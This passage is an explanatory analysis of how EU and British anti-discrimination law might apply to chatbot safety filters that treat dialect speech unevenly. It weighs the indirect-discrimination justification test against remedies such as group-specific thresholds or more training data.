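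European law covers services more directly. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination in goods and services available to the public. The ban includes indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts people of an ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify such a rule if the rule has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. EU law has similar rules on sex discrimination in services, but its protections for religion, disability, age and sexual orientation mainly concern employment.

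Britain's Equality Act 2010 applies a similar test to services, whether paid or free, and also covers religion, disability and sexual orientation. Neither the directive nor the Act requires proof of intent for indirect discrimination. Both appear to cover public chatbots, although how they apply to safety filters is largely untested. Neither protects dialect itself, so a user would have to show that a filter's treatment of a dialect disadvantages an ethnic or other protected group.

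The European test of justification fits the statistical problem fairly well. Preventing misuse is a legitimate aim, so a dispute would probably depend on whether the provider could have achieved the same safety with less burden on the group. Evidence that the filter ignores context or was trained on too little text in a dialect would then matter more than a gap in false positive rates alone.

The law also limits the remedies. Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group would equalize error rates, but they would treat people differently because of their ethnicity. In Europe that is generally direct discrimination, which a company usually can't justify, and in the United States it exposes the company to a claim of disparate treatment. Training the filter on more examples of a dialect carries much less legal risk, because the provider can then apply the same rule to everyone.
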